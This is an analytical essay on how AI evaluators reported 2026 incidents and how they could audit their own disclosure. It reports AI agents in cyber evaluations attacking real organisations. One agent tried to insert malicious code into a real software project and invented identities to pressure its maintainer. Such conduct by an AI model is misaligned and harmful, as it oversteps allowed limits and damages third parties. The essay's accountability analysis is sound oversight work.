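In July 2026 AISI was comparing two *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that an agent has to break into, using 122 runs across seven models. To see the most the models could do, it gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. On the morning of 28 July, its security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within about an hour AISI had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines.

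AISI published its *Incident Report* (2026) on 4 August, along with a technical report that the law firm Pinsent Masons says is 35 pages long. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

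AISI published enough detail for readers to calculate rates for themselves. The actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%), but nearly all of them came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two actions, both in a single run out of 35. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs. These rates are hard to generalise from because the runs weren't independent: some agents found and used accounts and instructions that earlier agents had left online. AISI warned that it couldn't yet say how likely such behaviour was in other conditions.

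AISI was also specific about its own mistakes. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and didn't reconsider soon enough as models improved. It hadn't told the agents what they mustn't do online. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules. AISI relied on general security monitoring instead of watching the evaluation as it ran, so the agents' unsanctioned activity went on for about three days. AISI added that some agents misbehaved even with a correct prompt, so the faulty prompt can't explain all of the misbehaviour.

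The report is less convincing where AISI praises itself. AISI wrote that it exists to uncover exactly this kind of behaviour, but it designed the evaluation to compare two cyber ranges and discovered the behaviour because of a security alert. The programmer Simon Willison, who summarised the technical report on his blog, was surprised that AISI had put no network restrictions on the agents. Given that and the disabled filters, he found it "entirely unsurprising" that the agents attacked real targets (Willison, 2026, *Incident Report*). AISI had at least published the details he needed to make this criticism.

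Before publishing, AISI told GitHub, which hosted the software project, about the incident and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had contacted. OpenAI (2026) reported that it first heard from AISI on 3 August, six days after AISI detected the problem and one day before the report came out. AISI had already contained the incident, so the delay probably did little damage. But an earlier warning would have let OpenAI check sooner whether other evaluators were testing the same model in similar conditions.

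AISI planned an independent review by METR but hadn't yet agreed on its scope. AISI also left open whether the agent had understood that it was dealing with real people. Anthropic's own review of the incident, published on 23 October, provided some relevant evidence. According to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was very difficult to steer away from the attack once it had begun, even when told that real developers were involved.

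### Irregular's misconfigured tests

The problem at Irregular came to light after OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, which led Anthropic to start checking its own cyber evaluations two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations, in each case from or through Irregular's test environment. Anthropic had told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but the machines were connected. The earliest incidents dated from April, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed them.

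Anthropic told Irregular and tried to contact all three organisations on 27 July. It had reached two of them by the time it published on 30 July, and neither had detected the attack. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that OpenAI's models had also been involved.

Irregular published its own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, on 14 August. It explains that Irregular's engineers had chosen a fictional company as the target of a simulated attack, and that the company's name turned out to match a real internet domain. The environment also had internet access by mistake, so in a few runs the models attacked the real website. Irregular wrote that this happened in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, which made it hard to spot. It had disabled the evaluation and reviewed the relevant logs, and it planned to have people read more of the models' work.

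In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said that Irregular's post gave no dates, named no one responsible for the fixes and set no criteria for checking them. "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader," he said. The Record also noted that Irregular hadn't said how many incidents there were. Readers can't work out the number from the rate of 1 in 10,000 without knowing how many simulations Irregular ran. The rate would allow for up to four incidents in 50,000 simulations and almost a hundred in a million.

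Woodward pointed out that Irregular gave three explanations for the matching name. It blamed human oversight, then said the real domain was obscure, and later warned that someone can register a matching domain after a test is designed. Checking names again before each run would prevent only the last problem. None of the explanations covers why the machines were online, which is the more basic fault.

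Irregular wrote in its post that it had made sure the affected outsiders were told, though The Record wrongly reported that the post didn't say whether they had been. Irregular didn't say how many outsiders were affected, who told them or when.

Woodward's remark about falsifiability also has an exception, which doesn't help Irregular. Irregular wrote in the summary of its post that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", but further down it mentioned giving only "some of the relevant parties" time to finish their disclosures. Google had not commented. Five weeks later it confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems during Irregular's tests in May. Constantin (2026) reported in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular then said all four developers' incidents were part of the same issue and that it had told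 the developers in late July.

Before that, a reporter had asked Irregular whether other clients were affected. Its spokesperson declined to go into details, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. That helped keep a fourth company's incidents secret for another six weeks, although declining to comment is a sound policy for protecting unreleased models.

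Irregular's founders have since said more in interviews. Omer Nevo, the chief technology officer, told Globes that one of Anthropic's incidents resulted partly from instructions that Anthropic had given its model and Irregular couldn't see, and that Irregular had lost no customers (*Irregular at center of tech giants' hacking storm*). In November the chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames 'Error'*. He said that staff hadn't set up the isolation controls as intended and that the company had fixed this the same day, presumably meaning the day it was discovered, since some of the attacks had taken place months earlier.

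Time pressure is a plausible cause, because Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete its evaluations. Irregular and its customers could also change these deadlines, so the August post should have listed them as a contributing cause. The post mentions them only as background.

Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) cited an anonymous source who said Irregular had cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new way to contain them. This was the most concrete fix reported, and a customer could easily check it, but Irregular's own post a week later promised only "new and robust protocols".

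Irregular also promised a white paper on how to run cyber evaluations safely but gave no date, and it had apparently not published one by early December 2026. Lahav published an 11,000-word essay on the future of AI security in August, but Bloomberg noted that the essay didn't explain what had gone wrong.

### Five accounts of one problem

Irregular and the four developers each described the same fault to the public, over a period of seven weeks:

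| Organisation | Date | Reported scale | Irregular's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July | Three organisations, six runs | A "misunderstanding" between the two companies, which both could have caught |
| OpenAI | 4 August | One website | A misconfigured test environment |
| Meta | 5 August | One company | A misconfiguration by Irregular |
| Irregular | 14 August | No total | Human oversight and unintended internet access |
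| Google | 18 September | Three companies | Irregular ran the test |

Anthropic was the only developer that publicly accepted some of the blame. It listed precautions that both companies had neglected, such as checking for internet connections before the tests, and promised to approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. OpenAI thanked Irregular for its partnership and promised to review how it agrees with outside testers on internet access, monitoring and incident reports. Meta told Gizmodo that it had learned of the problem from Irregular and would publish a full retrospective.

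The accounts disagree about how far the problem extended. Irregular traced the issue to "a single evaluation scenario", but Anthropic wrote that each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. Nevo told Globes that not all of Anthropic's cases involved Irregular, though Globes may have translated him loosely. Anthropic linked all three to Irregular's environment. If the fault was in one scenario, disabling it would be enough, but if several scenarios shared an open connection, Irregular also had to check every other test that used the same machines.

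Readers can't work out how many organisations the models broke into. The developers' figures add up to eight, but several models attacked the same domain, so the true number could be from three to eight. This range doesn't include most of the 15 systems that ran a malicious software package one Claude model had published. Irregular could have given the total without naming any victim.

Irregular has a point in claiming that these weren't "materially separate incidents". Constantin argues that four developers losing control of their models would reveal something new about what AI can do, while one badly configured test is a problem with a supplier. But if an AI model breaks into a company's database, that company has suffered an incident, whatever the cause. An evaluator should report both how many faults it found and how many people or organisations each one affected.

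Google's reason for staying silent shows why evaluators can't leave disclosure to developers. Google had known about the break-ins since July but didn't think they warranted disclosure, because they did no harm and the model stopped each time it realised that the company was real. It confirmed them only after the Wall Street Journal contacted it, according to Willison (2026). The model's behaviour was reassuring, but the evaluator's mistake was the same whether or not the model stopped.

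When the party affected by an incident also publishes a report, readers can compare the accounts. In October 2026 the evaluation company Trajectory Labs gave AI agents an impossible task, and the agents searched Epoch AI's live website for answers. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) reports that the agents probed the site and impersonated staff, but accessed no private data. Trajectory published its own report the same day, in which it admitted that oversight had lapsed while a manager was on medical leave.

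Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, argues that both organisations stayed honest because each knew the other would publish. This is plausible, though two reports are little evidence. Most of the companies affected by Irregular's tests are anonymous, so they have not checked its account in this way. Epoch also proposed three minimum standards for evaluators: informed consent before a test, active monitoring during it and full reporting afterwards.

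### Scoring the two reports

An incident report should answer eight questions. The table below scores the answers AISI and Irregular published in August 2026, excluding their later interviews and other companies' statements. A 2 means an outsider could check the answer, a 1 means the answer is vague or incomplete, and a 0 means there is no answer.

| Question | AISI | Irregular |
|---|---|---|
| How many incidents were there, and in how many runs? | 2: 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs | 1: a rate without a total |
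| When did it start, and when did the evaluator detect and contain it? | 2: 25 July, 28 July, within an hour | 0: no dates for any of these |
| Which models and safeguards were involved? | 2: both named, with filters off | 0: no models named |
| What caused it, including the evaluator's own mistakes? | 2: several specific design faults | 1: explains the name but not the open connection |
| Who was affected, and who told them when? | 1: GitHub named, no dates | 1: parties told, no numbers or dates |
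| What else did the evaluator review? | 1: all 122 runs; audit of older tests unfinished | 1: "all relevant logs"; audit unfinished |
| Who will fix what by when, and how can others check? | 1: specific fixes, no deadlines | 1: general fixes, no deadlines |
| Will anyone independent review it? | 1: METR, scope undecided | 0: no review announced |
| Total out of 16 | 12 | 5 |

Another reader might change a few of these scores by a point, but the gap is too large for that to affect the order. Confidentiality agreements may have prevented Irregular from naming its customers' models, but it could have given the number of incidents and the date it fixed the fault without naming any customer.

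The scores measure the reports, not how careful the evaluators were. AISI deliberately gave agents an open internet connection without telling them how they could use it, which was arguably worse than an accidental misconfiguration. Irregular's mistake did more damage, because models broke into real companies. It was also easier for AISI to describe its failure because, as a public body, it didn't have to worry about losing customers.

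AISI lost most of its points on next steps. Evaluators can describe what went wrong within days but often don't yet know how long the fixes will take. They could still name the person responsible for each fix and the date of the next update.

### Speed and completeness

AISI published its report seven days after it detected its incident. Irregular published a much less informative report 18 days after Anthropic warned it, so taking longer doesn't guarantee a more complete report.

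Publishing quickly can help others find similar problems. Anthropic started its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, and by the following day it had found all three incidents, which had gone unnoticed for up to three months. But a warning only helps if other evaluators are willing to pause and check their tests, and AISI started its own test with open internet access on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's disclosure.

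Evaluators have good reasons to withhold some details. If an organisation hasn't yet fixed the weakness a model exploited, a detailed report could lead other attackers to it. Anthropic withheld most transcripts for the time being to protect the organisations involved. Early explanations can also be wrong, especially about what a model understood or intended, and people tend to remember the first version.

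An evaluator can handle this by publishing twice. A few days after Anthropic's warning, Irregular could have written something like this:

> On 27 July we learned that one of our test environments had an unintended connection to the internet. Models from more than one developer used it to attack real systems. We have shut down the environment and are contacting the affected organisations. We don't yet know how many there are. By 31 August we will publish the number, the dates and the cause, or explain why we can't.

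This notice names no customer and would not help an attacker. It would also have told the public that other developers were affected, without waiting for any of them to announce it. The evaluator can publish the full report once it has finished its review, then mark and date any later changes. Anthropic did so for even a minor mistake on 3 August, when it corrected the name of an evaluation in its report and added a dated note.

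### Correcting published numbers

A wrong number rarely requires action within an hour, but other people may copy it into charts and papers for months.

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in the statistical model behind its time horizons. The correction lowered the results for recent models by up to 20%. METR keeps its test results, so it can correct this kind of mistake without retesting any models. But the table it published in January was already in circulation, so two people can quote different METR figures for the same model.

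Such an error has little effect on the long-term trend. Suppose the best time horizon appears to rise from 1 hour to 16 hours in a year, which is four doublings, or one every 3 months. If a correction then lowers the last figure by 20%, to 12.8 hours, the time horizon doubled log₂(12.8) ≈ 3.7 times, or once every 3.3 months. The error matters much more if someone uses a single figure to make a decision. If a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 14 hours, the correction determines whether the developer has to provide them.

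Epoch AI had a larger problem with FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that OpenAI funded. In June 2026 it published a second version, which dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. The hardest tier now has 43 problems, down from 50. Because most of the problems are private, outsiders had little chance of telling which published scores the errors affected.

Scores from the old version can't be converted to the new one with a formula. Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems, 42 of them with faulty answer keys, and a model gets credit for 40 of the 58 sound problems and 5 of the faulty ones. Its published score is 45%, but it solved 69% of the sound problems. After someone corrects the answer keys, its score could be anywhere from 40% to 82%. (In practice, some errors, such as a misprint that confuses nobody, won't change any scores.)

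If only the answer key was wrong, the evaluator can mark the stored answers again. If the question changed, the evaluator has to run the model again, which may be impossible if the developer has withdrawn the model. If it can't rerun the model, the evaluator should keep the old score on the page, labelled with the test version, and leave it off the chart of new scores.

In a correction notice, the evaluator should state who found the error and when, list the old and new figures side by side, and say whether any conclusion changes. It should also contact anyone it knows has relied on the old figure, such as a developer that quoted it in a system card or an official who used it in a briefing.

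## Auditing an organisation's own disclosure practice

An evaluator that wants to know whether it withholds or reveals too much has to check for itself, because outsiders can sometimes spot a wrong number but can't object to the omission of a fact they have never heard of. One way to check is a yearly audit of what it has published and what it has withheld.

No evaluator appears to have published an audit of its own disclosure practice. METR has described how it catches leaks, and researchers and lawmakers have devised ways for outsiders to oversee evaluators. The audit procedure proposed below borrows from both.

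### What METR already does

METR keeps a log of slips and near-misses and reviews each one. A slip might be an unreleased model's real name appearing in a shared document, and a near-miss might be an email almost sent to the wrong person. Staff flag possible lapses in a dedicated chat channel, and METR makes a point of praising people who handle secrets carefully. This encouragement matters because the log depends on people reporting their own mistakes.

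METR rehearses sensitive questions with new employees, takes advice from outside security experts, and runs security tests and audits at least once a year.

All of these tools look for information that got out. METR doesn't describe a similar log for information it should have published but didn't, although it has publicly admitted some omissions, such as the unflattering claims it left out of its Frontier Risk Report.

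An evaluator could easily extend the rehearsals by asking each member of staff 20 questions, ten about secrets and ten about things it has already published, such as who funds it or whether a developer could block its report. Someone who declined every question would leak nothing but would fail the ten about published information.

### Why a security certificate doesn't test candour

METR's SOC 2 Type I certification covers the design of its security controls. The controls METR lists include phishing-resistant login, a list of approved programs for staff computers, and automatic escalation of security alerts left unresolved for 12 hours. These controls give developers good reason to trust METR with secrets, but they wouldn't reveal that an evaluator had left a conflict of interest out of a report. An evaluator that published nothing could earn the same certificate, and the more demanding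 Type II audit wouldn't test candour either.

METR doesn't claim that its certificate shows anything more. Still, a donor who reads that an evaluator is "independently audited" could easily assume that someone has checked its reports. It would be much clearer to say "An outside auditor examined our security controls."

### A yearly audit

In an evaluator with 20 staff, two people could probably carry out this audit in two weeks, which is about 0.5% of the organisation's working year:

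1. **Set the rules.** Write down the period, the sample sizes and what will count as a failure before opening any files.
2. **Draw a sample.** Choose, for example, five publications, three funding applications, three donor reports and four talks at random. Add every incident report and every report from which a developer removed something.
3. **List what each item disclosed and withheld.** Use the records of earlier decisions about disclosure tiers, and a published reporting standard as a checklist for anything that nobody recorded.
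4. **Compare claims across readers.** Pick one project and put what the public, funders, donors and the developer read about it side by side.
5. **Re-examine old secrets.** Ask two reviewers to judge separately whether a random sample of withheld items should stay secret.
6. **Test what an outsider could infer.** Ask someone who doesn't know the restricted facts to work them out from public material.
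7. **Publish the findings.** Include the failures, the planned changes and whether last year's changes took place.

Several of these steps adapt advice about auditing developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors set their questions and criteria before they know the results, so that they can't adjust them to suit a conclusion. It also suggests systematically comparing a developer's public and private documents to detect selective disclosure.

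An evaluator's documents will naturally differ in detail for different readers, but reviewers should check whether two readers would form different beliefs about the same thing, such as how much access the evaluator had or how sure it is of the result. This check would have caught a difference between METR's two accounts of its Frontier Risk Report, because donors who read only the progress report didn't learn that companies could leave silently.

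The randomly chosen publications and the ones added on purpose need separate totals. If reviewers find that the conflict statement is missing from one of five random publications and four of five redacted ones, the combined rate of 50% is far from the actual rate in either group (20% and 80%).

The inference test has to allow for lucky guesses. For each of 20 restricted facts, the evaluator can toss a coin to decide whether to write down the fact or a plausible false version. The tester spends a day with the public material and then marks each statement true or false. Someone who only guesses will get 10 right on average, and 15 or more only about 2% of the time. A score of 15 therefore suggests the tester did better than chance.

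But clumsy false statements would also produce a high score. To check for this, a second tester can mark the same statements without reading the public material. If both testers do well, the false statements are too easy to spot. The list is sensitive, so the testers should be colleagues from outside the project, and the evaluator should leave out anything they aren't allowed to see under its agreement with a developer.

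The evaluator can publish the score but withhold the successful guesses until it has removed the clues or the facts are no longer secret. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a developer could publish a summary of its audit with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. An evaluator could ask its reviewers for the same statement.

### Measuring both kinds of failure

An evaluator could eliminate leaks by never publishing anything, so it needs to measure over-disclosure and under-disclosure together. Some of these measures build on things that organisations already do:

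| Measure | What to count | Documented practice |
|---|---|---|
| **Over-disclosure** | | |
| Slips | Times restricted information reached someone who shouldn't have it | METR keeps a log |
| Near-misses | Times this almost happened | METR keeps a log |
| Successful inferences | Restricted facts that a tester worked out, compared with chance | METR warns staff about inference, but the test is a proposal |
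| **Under-disclosure** | | |
| Missing conflict statements | Publications that don't mention payment, free model use or other ties | ISED asks for a statement; the count is a proposal |
| Unexplained redactions | Removed passages whose general kind and importance the report doesn't give | METR describes some redactions; the count is a proposal |
| Time to correction | Days from the first report of an error to a public correction | Anthropic has dated a correction; the measure is a proposal |
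| Overdue secrets | Withheld items that nobody has reviewed by their review date | Conjecture planned quarterly reviews; the count is a proposal |

A rise in recorded slips can be a good sign. If an evaluator records two slips and no near-misses one year, then three slips and 25 near-misses the next, its staff have probably become better at noticing and reporting problems. Near-misses are much more common than slips in most workplaces, so a log with no near-misses is more worrying than a long one. The evaluator should also record who discovered each slip. If a developer or journalist found it first, that suggests the log is missing others.

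The time to correction has to include errors that the evaluator hasn't corrected yet. Suppose it corrected four errors after 3, 5, 8 and 12 days, and has known about a fifth for 200 days. If it counts only the corrected errors, it will report a longest delay of 12 days instead of 200. A long delay can have a good explanation, so the report should give the reason beside the number. For example, METR took almost four months to describe the attack on its systems, but strengthened its defences in the meantime.

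Brundage and colleagues warn that people tend to work towards a measure once it becomes a target, and lose sight of what it was meant to achieve. Staff could reduce the number of overdue secrets to zero in an afternoon by renewing every restriction without reading the files. Reviewers therefore also judge a sample of secrets again as part of the audit.

### Re-judging 50 secrets

Suppose two reviewers, A and B, each look at the same 50 withheld items and decide whether to keep them secret or release them:

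| | B keeps | B releases | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **A keeps** | 28 | 7 | 35 |
| **A releases** | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| **Total** | 33 | 17 | 50 |

Reviewers A and B agree on 38 of the 50 items, or 76%, but some agreement would occur by chance. A keeps 70% of the items and B keeps 66%. If each reviewer made the same number of keep and release decisions but assigned them to items at random, both would keep an item 0.70 × 0.66 = 46.2% of the time, and both would release it 0.30 × 0.34 = 10.2% of the time. The agreement expected by chance is therefore 56.4%.

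*Cohen's kappa*, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, measures how far two people's agreement exceeds chance. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.76 − 0.564) / (1 − 0.564) ≈ 0.45.

Kappa is 1 if the reviewers always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would predict. The reviewers here achieved a little under half of the possible improvement over chance. This counts as "moderate" agreement on a widely used scale, but it is poor for publication decisions, because the outcome for 12 of the 50 items depends on who reviews them.

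A and B disagreed on 12 items. One was stricter on 7 and the other on 5, so neither is much stricter overall, and the rule they are applying is probably unclear. If A had wanted to withhold all 12 and B had wanted to release them, the explanation would be that A is more cautious.

The evaluator should read the 12 items on which reviewers A and B disagree to find out where the rule is unclear. The seven that only A would withhold may mostly be weaknesses in safeguards that developers say they have repaired but A wants retested. The five that only B would withhold may mostly be questions from an old test that B thinks the evaluator might reuse. The rule "restrict until the reason no longer applies" settles neither case. The evaluator could replace it with two more specific rules: publish a weakness once a new test fails to reproduce it, and publish harmless test questions a year after their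 last use. The reviewers should try the new rules on a fresh sample, because they will have discussed the old items.

The evaluator should act sooner on the ten items that both reviewers would release. They make up 20% of the sample, with a 95% interval of 11% to 33%, so the evaluator probably has many more items that it no longer needs to keep secret. It should release the ten unless an agreement with a developer forbids it, in which case it can ask the developer for permission.

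With 50 items, kappa's 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.7, so a change from 0.45 to 0.55 the following year would mean very little. Kappa can also mislead when nearly all the decisions are the same. If both reviewers withheld the same 44 items and each withheld three more that the other would release, they would agree 88% of the time, but kappa would be slightly below zero. The evaluator should therefore publish the whole table. McCaslin and colleagues already ask developers to report how closely their human graders agree, so evaluators can reasonably report the same for their own reviewers.

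### Who should carry out the audit

A high kappa shows that two reviewers agree, but both could still be wrong. If they work for the same evaluator, they may share its view that a certain developer is too important to upset, and both choose to withhold information for that reason.

Internal reviewers have the best access, because they can read every funding application and restricted file without a new confidentiality agreement, and they know where to look. But Brundage and colleagues consider a developer's internal audit team too dependent on the company to provide credible assurance on its own, and the same is true of an evaluator's internal reviewers. An evaluator can reduce this problem by choosing reviewers who don't manage its relationships with developers or donors, and by having them report to its board.

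A reviewer from another evaluator understands the work, has less reason to protect the organisation, and would probably notice if a report left out, for example, the token budget. However, agreements with developers may prevent the reviewer from seeing many of the withheld items. The field is also small enough that the reviewer may be a competitor, a friend or a future employer. In METR's planned review of AISI's cyber incident, for example, METR would be reviewing one of its own funders. If two evaluators review each other, each has a reason to be lenient. It would be better for three or more to form a circle in which none reviews its own reviewer.

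Both methods depend on the evaluator's willingness to give outsiders access, which an outside body with legal powers could require. The idea of such a body responds to an old complaint. At a workshop in October 2024, Lama Ahmad of OpenAI said there was no clear framework for deciding which outside evaluators to trust and on which subjects, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). Deb Raji, who studies AI audits, added that audits and certification had little standardisation.

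Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The United States created that board after the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, to oversee the firms that audit public companies. The AI version would be a nonprofit whose standards the government approves. It would set requirements for auditors and inspect their work, and it could withdraw their accreditation. Auditors would have to document their methods well enough for another auditor to repeat them, so that their work could be inspected.

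The paper also calls for public registers of conflicts of interest and limits on how much an auditor earns from one client. In other industries, concern typically starts when a client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Such limits would be hard to apply to AI, as the paper acknowledges, because there are so few frontier developers. An evaluator paid equally by five of them would get 20% of its fees from each, which exceeds both thresholds.

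An oversight body has its own risks. Brundage and colleagues warn that rigid standards could turn audits into box-ticking, while loose ones would let developers shop around for a favourable auditor. A body that checks only whether auditors followed procedure could also miss a report that is complete on paper but misleading. Such a body would take time to build, so evaluators can't wait for it. Some of the paper's contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and Epoch AI, which the body might one day inspect, so the stricter oversight they support could be somewhat inconvenient for them. However, evaluators could also gain a lot of work if audits became standard.

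For now, the most practical arrangement is probably a yearly internal audit, partly checked by a reviewer from another evaluator. The reviewer could re-judge 15 of the 50 withheld items, picked at random from those the audited organisation is free to show, and state how many items they were not allowed to see.

### What the 2026 laws require of auditors

Illinois and California passed laws in 2026 that regulate some AI auditors, but neither state regulates evaluators in general. A company that tests a model before release but does not check compliance with a state law would probably not have to follow any of these laws.

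*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois became the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety and transparency duties on large AI developers when its governor signed the act on 6 July. Illinois is the only one of the three that requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's two new laws cover auditors instead. One creates a compulsory registry for people who audit compliance with state law, and the other lets auditors apply to become "independent verification organisations".

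| | Illinois audits | California registry | California verification organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Audits start in 2028 | Registration compulsory from 2029 | State must publish criteria by 2028 |
| Who must comply | Firms that large developers hire for their yearly audit | Anyone auditing AI controls needed to comply with state law | Auditors that choose to apply |
| Independence | No financial interest in each other; fee can't depend on the result | No interest likely to impair judgement; no auditing of own work | Fee can't depend on the result; no control by the client |
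| What the auditor discloses about itself | Staff, conflicts, methods and kind of information reviewed | Certifications, standards and the basis for claims about its accuracy | Methods, and relevant changes in governance or funding |
| Who receives this | The public, after the developer's redactions | The public, without trade secrets | The state agency and legislature |
| Penalty for the auditor | None | Removal from the registry | Suspension or loss of status |

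The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Under the act, an auditor checks whether the developer has followed its published safety framework and met related duties. The auditor must have experience working with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety, and its lead auditor must sign the results.

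The Illinois act leaves publication to the developer, which has 30 days to put a redacted copy of the report on its website. The developer must describe and justify what it removed, as far as it can without revealing the redacted information. The act doesn't give the auditor a right to say whether the redactions were fair, and even state officials who ask for the report can receive a redacted version. METR has better terms with Anthropic, which let it say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

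Developers can also restrict how auditors take notes or copies, and make them read documents on company premises. These are sensible precautions against theft, but they could leave the auditor with few records, which would make its reasoning hard to check in a later audit. Only developers face fines, of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

California's registry law is stricter about records. It requires auditors to keep the documents that support their results for ten years (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Their reports must also state which matters within the audit's scope they didn't assess, and any important gaps in their evidence or access. Illinois has no such explicit requirement. But California requires only that auditors give the report to the company they audited, so the public may never read about those gaps. A law that combined California's statement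 of limits with Illinois's duty to publish would be more useful than either.

The California registry will let anyone report misconduct by a registered auditor, and auditors can't prevent their own employees from reporting or punish them for it. The state may then investigate, but it must give the auditor a chance to fix the problem or contest the complaint before removing the auditor from the registry. The law doesn't require the state to publish complaints, so a clean entry in the registry is weak evidence of good conduct. State-licensed accountants can mostly follow their own profession's standards instead.

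Lawmakers weakened one of the independence rules. Earlier drafts would have banned auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. The final version bans individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit. It keeps a 12-month gap in the other direction, for people who had a significant role at the client in the work being audited. Brundage and colleagues recommend gaps in both directions. A gap after the audit matters because an auditor who hopes to join a developer next month may already be treating it leniently. Lawmakers also dropped a general ban on disclosing confidential information, so confidentiality now depends on contracts and other laws.

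The voluntary scheme, which the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney calls the first law of its kind in the country, comes closest to requiring evaluators to report on their own disclosure. Under the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), each verification organisation must send the state a yearly report on its methods and on any changes in governance or funding that affect its independence. If it redacts the documents, it must describe and justify the redactions in any published version and keep the originals for five years. The state must consider misleading statements in audit reports, as well as cybersecurity lapses, when it writes its rules for suspending organisations.

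But an evaluator that dislikes these terms can choose not to apply. One that does apply could reuse much of its yearly audit, which already checks its conflict statements and redactions. The law doesn't require the number of slips, the time to correction or the share of secrets past their review date, so including them would be voluntary.
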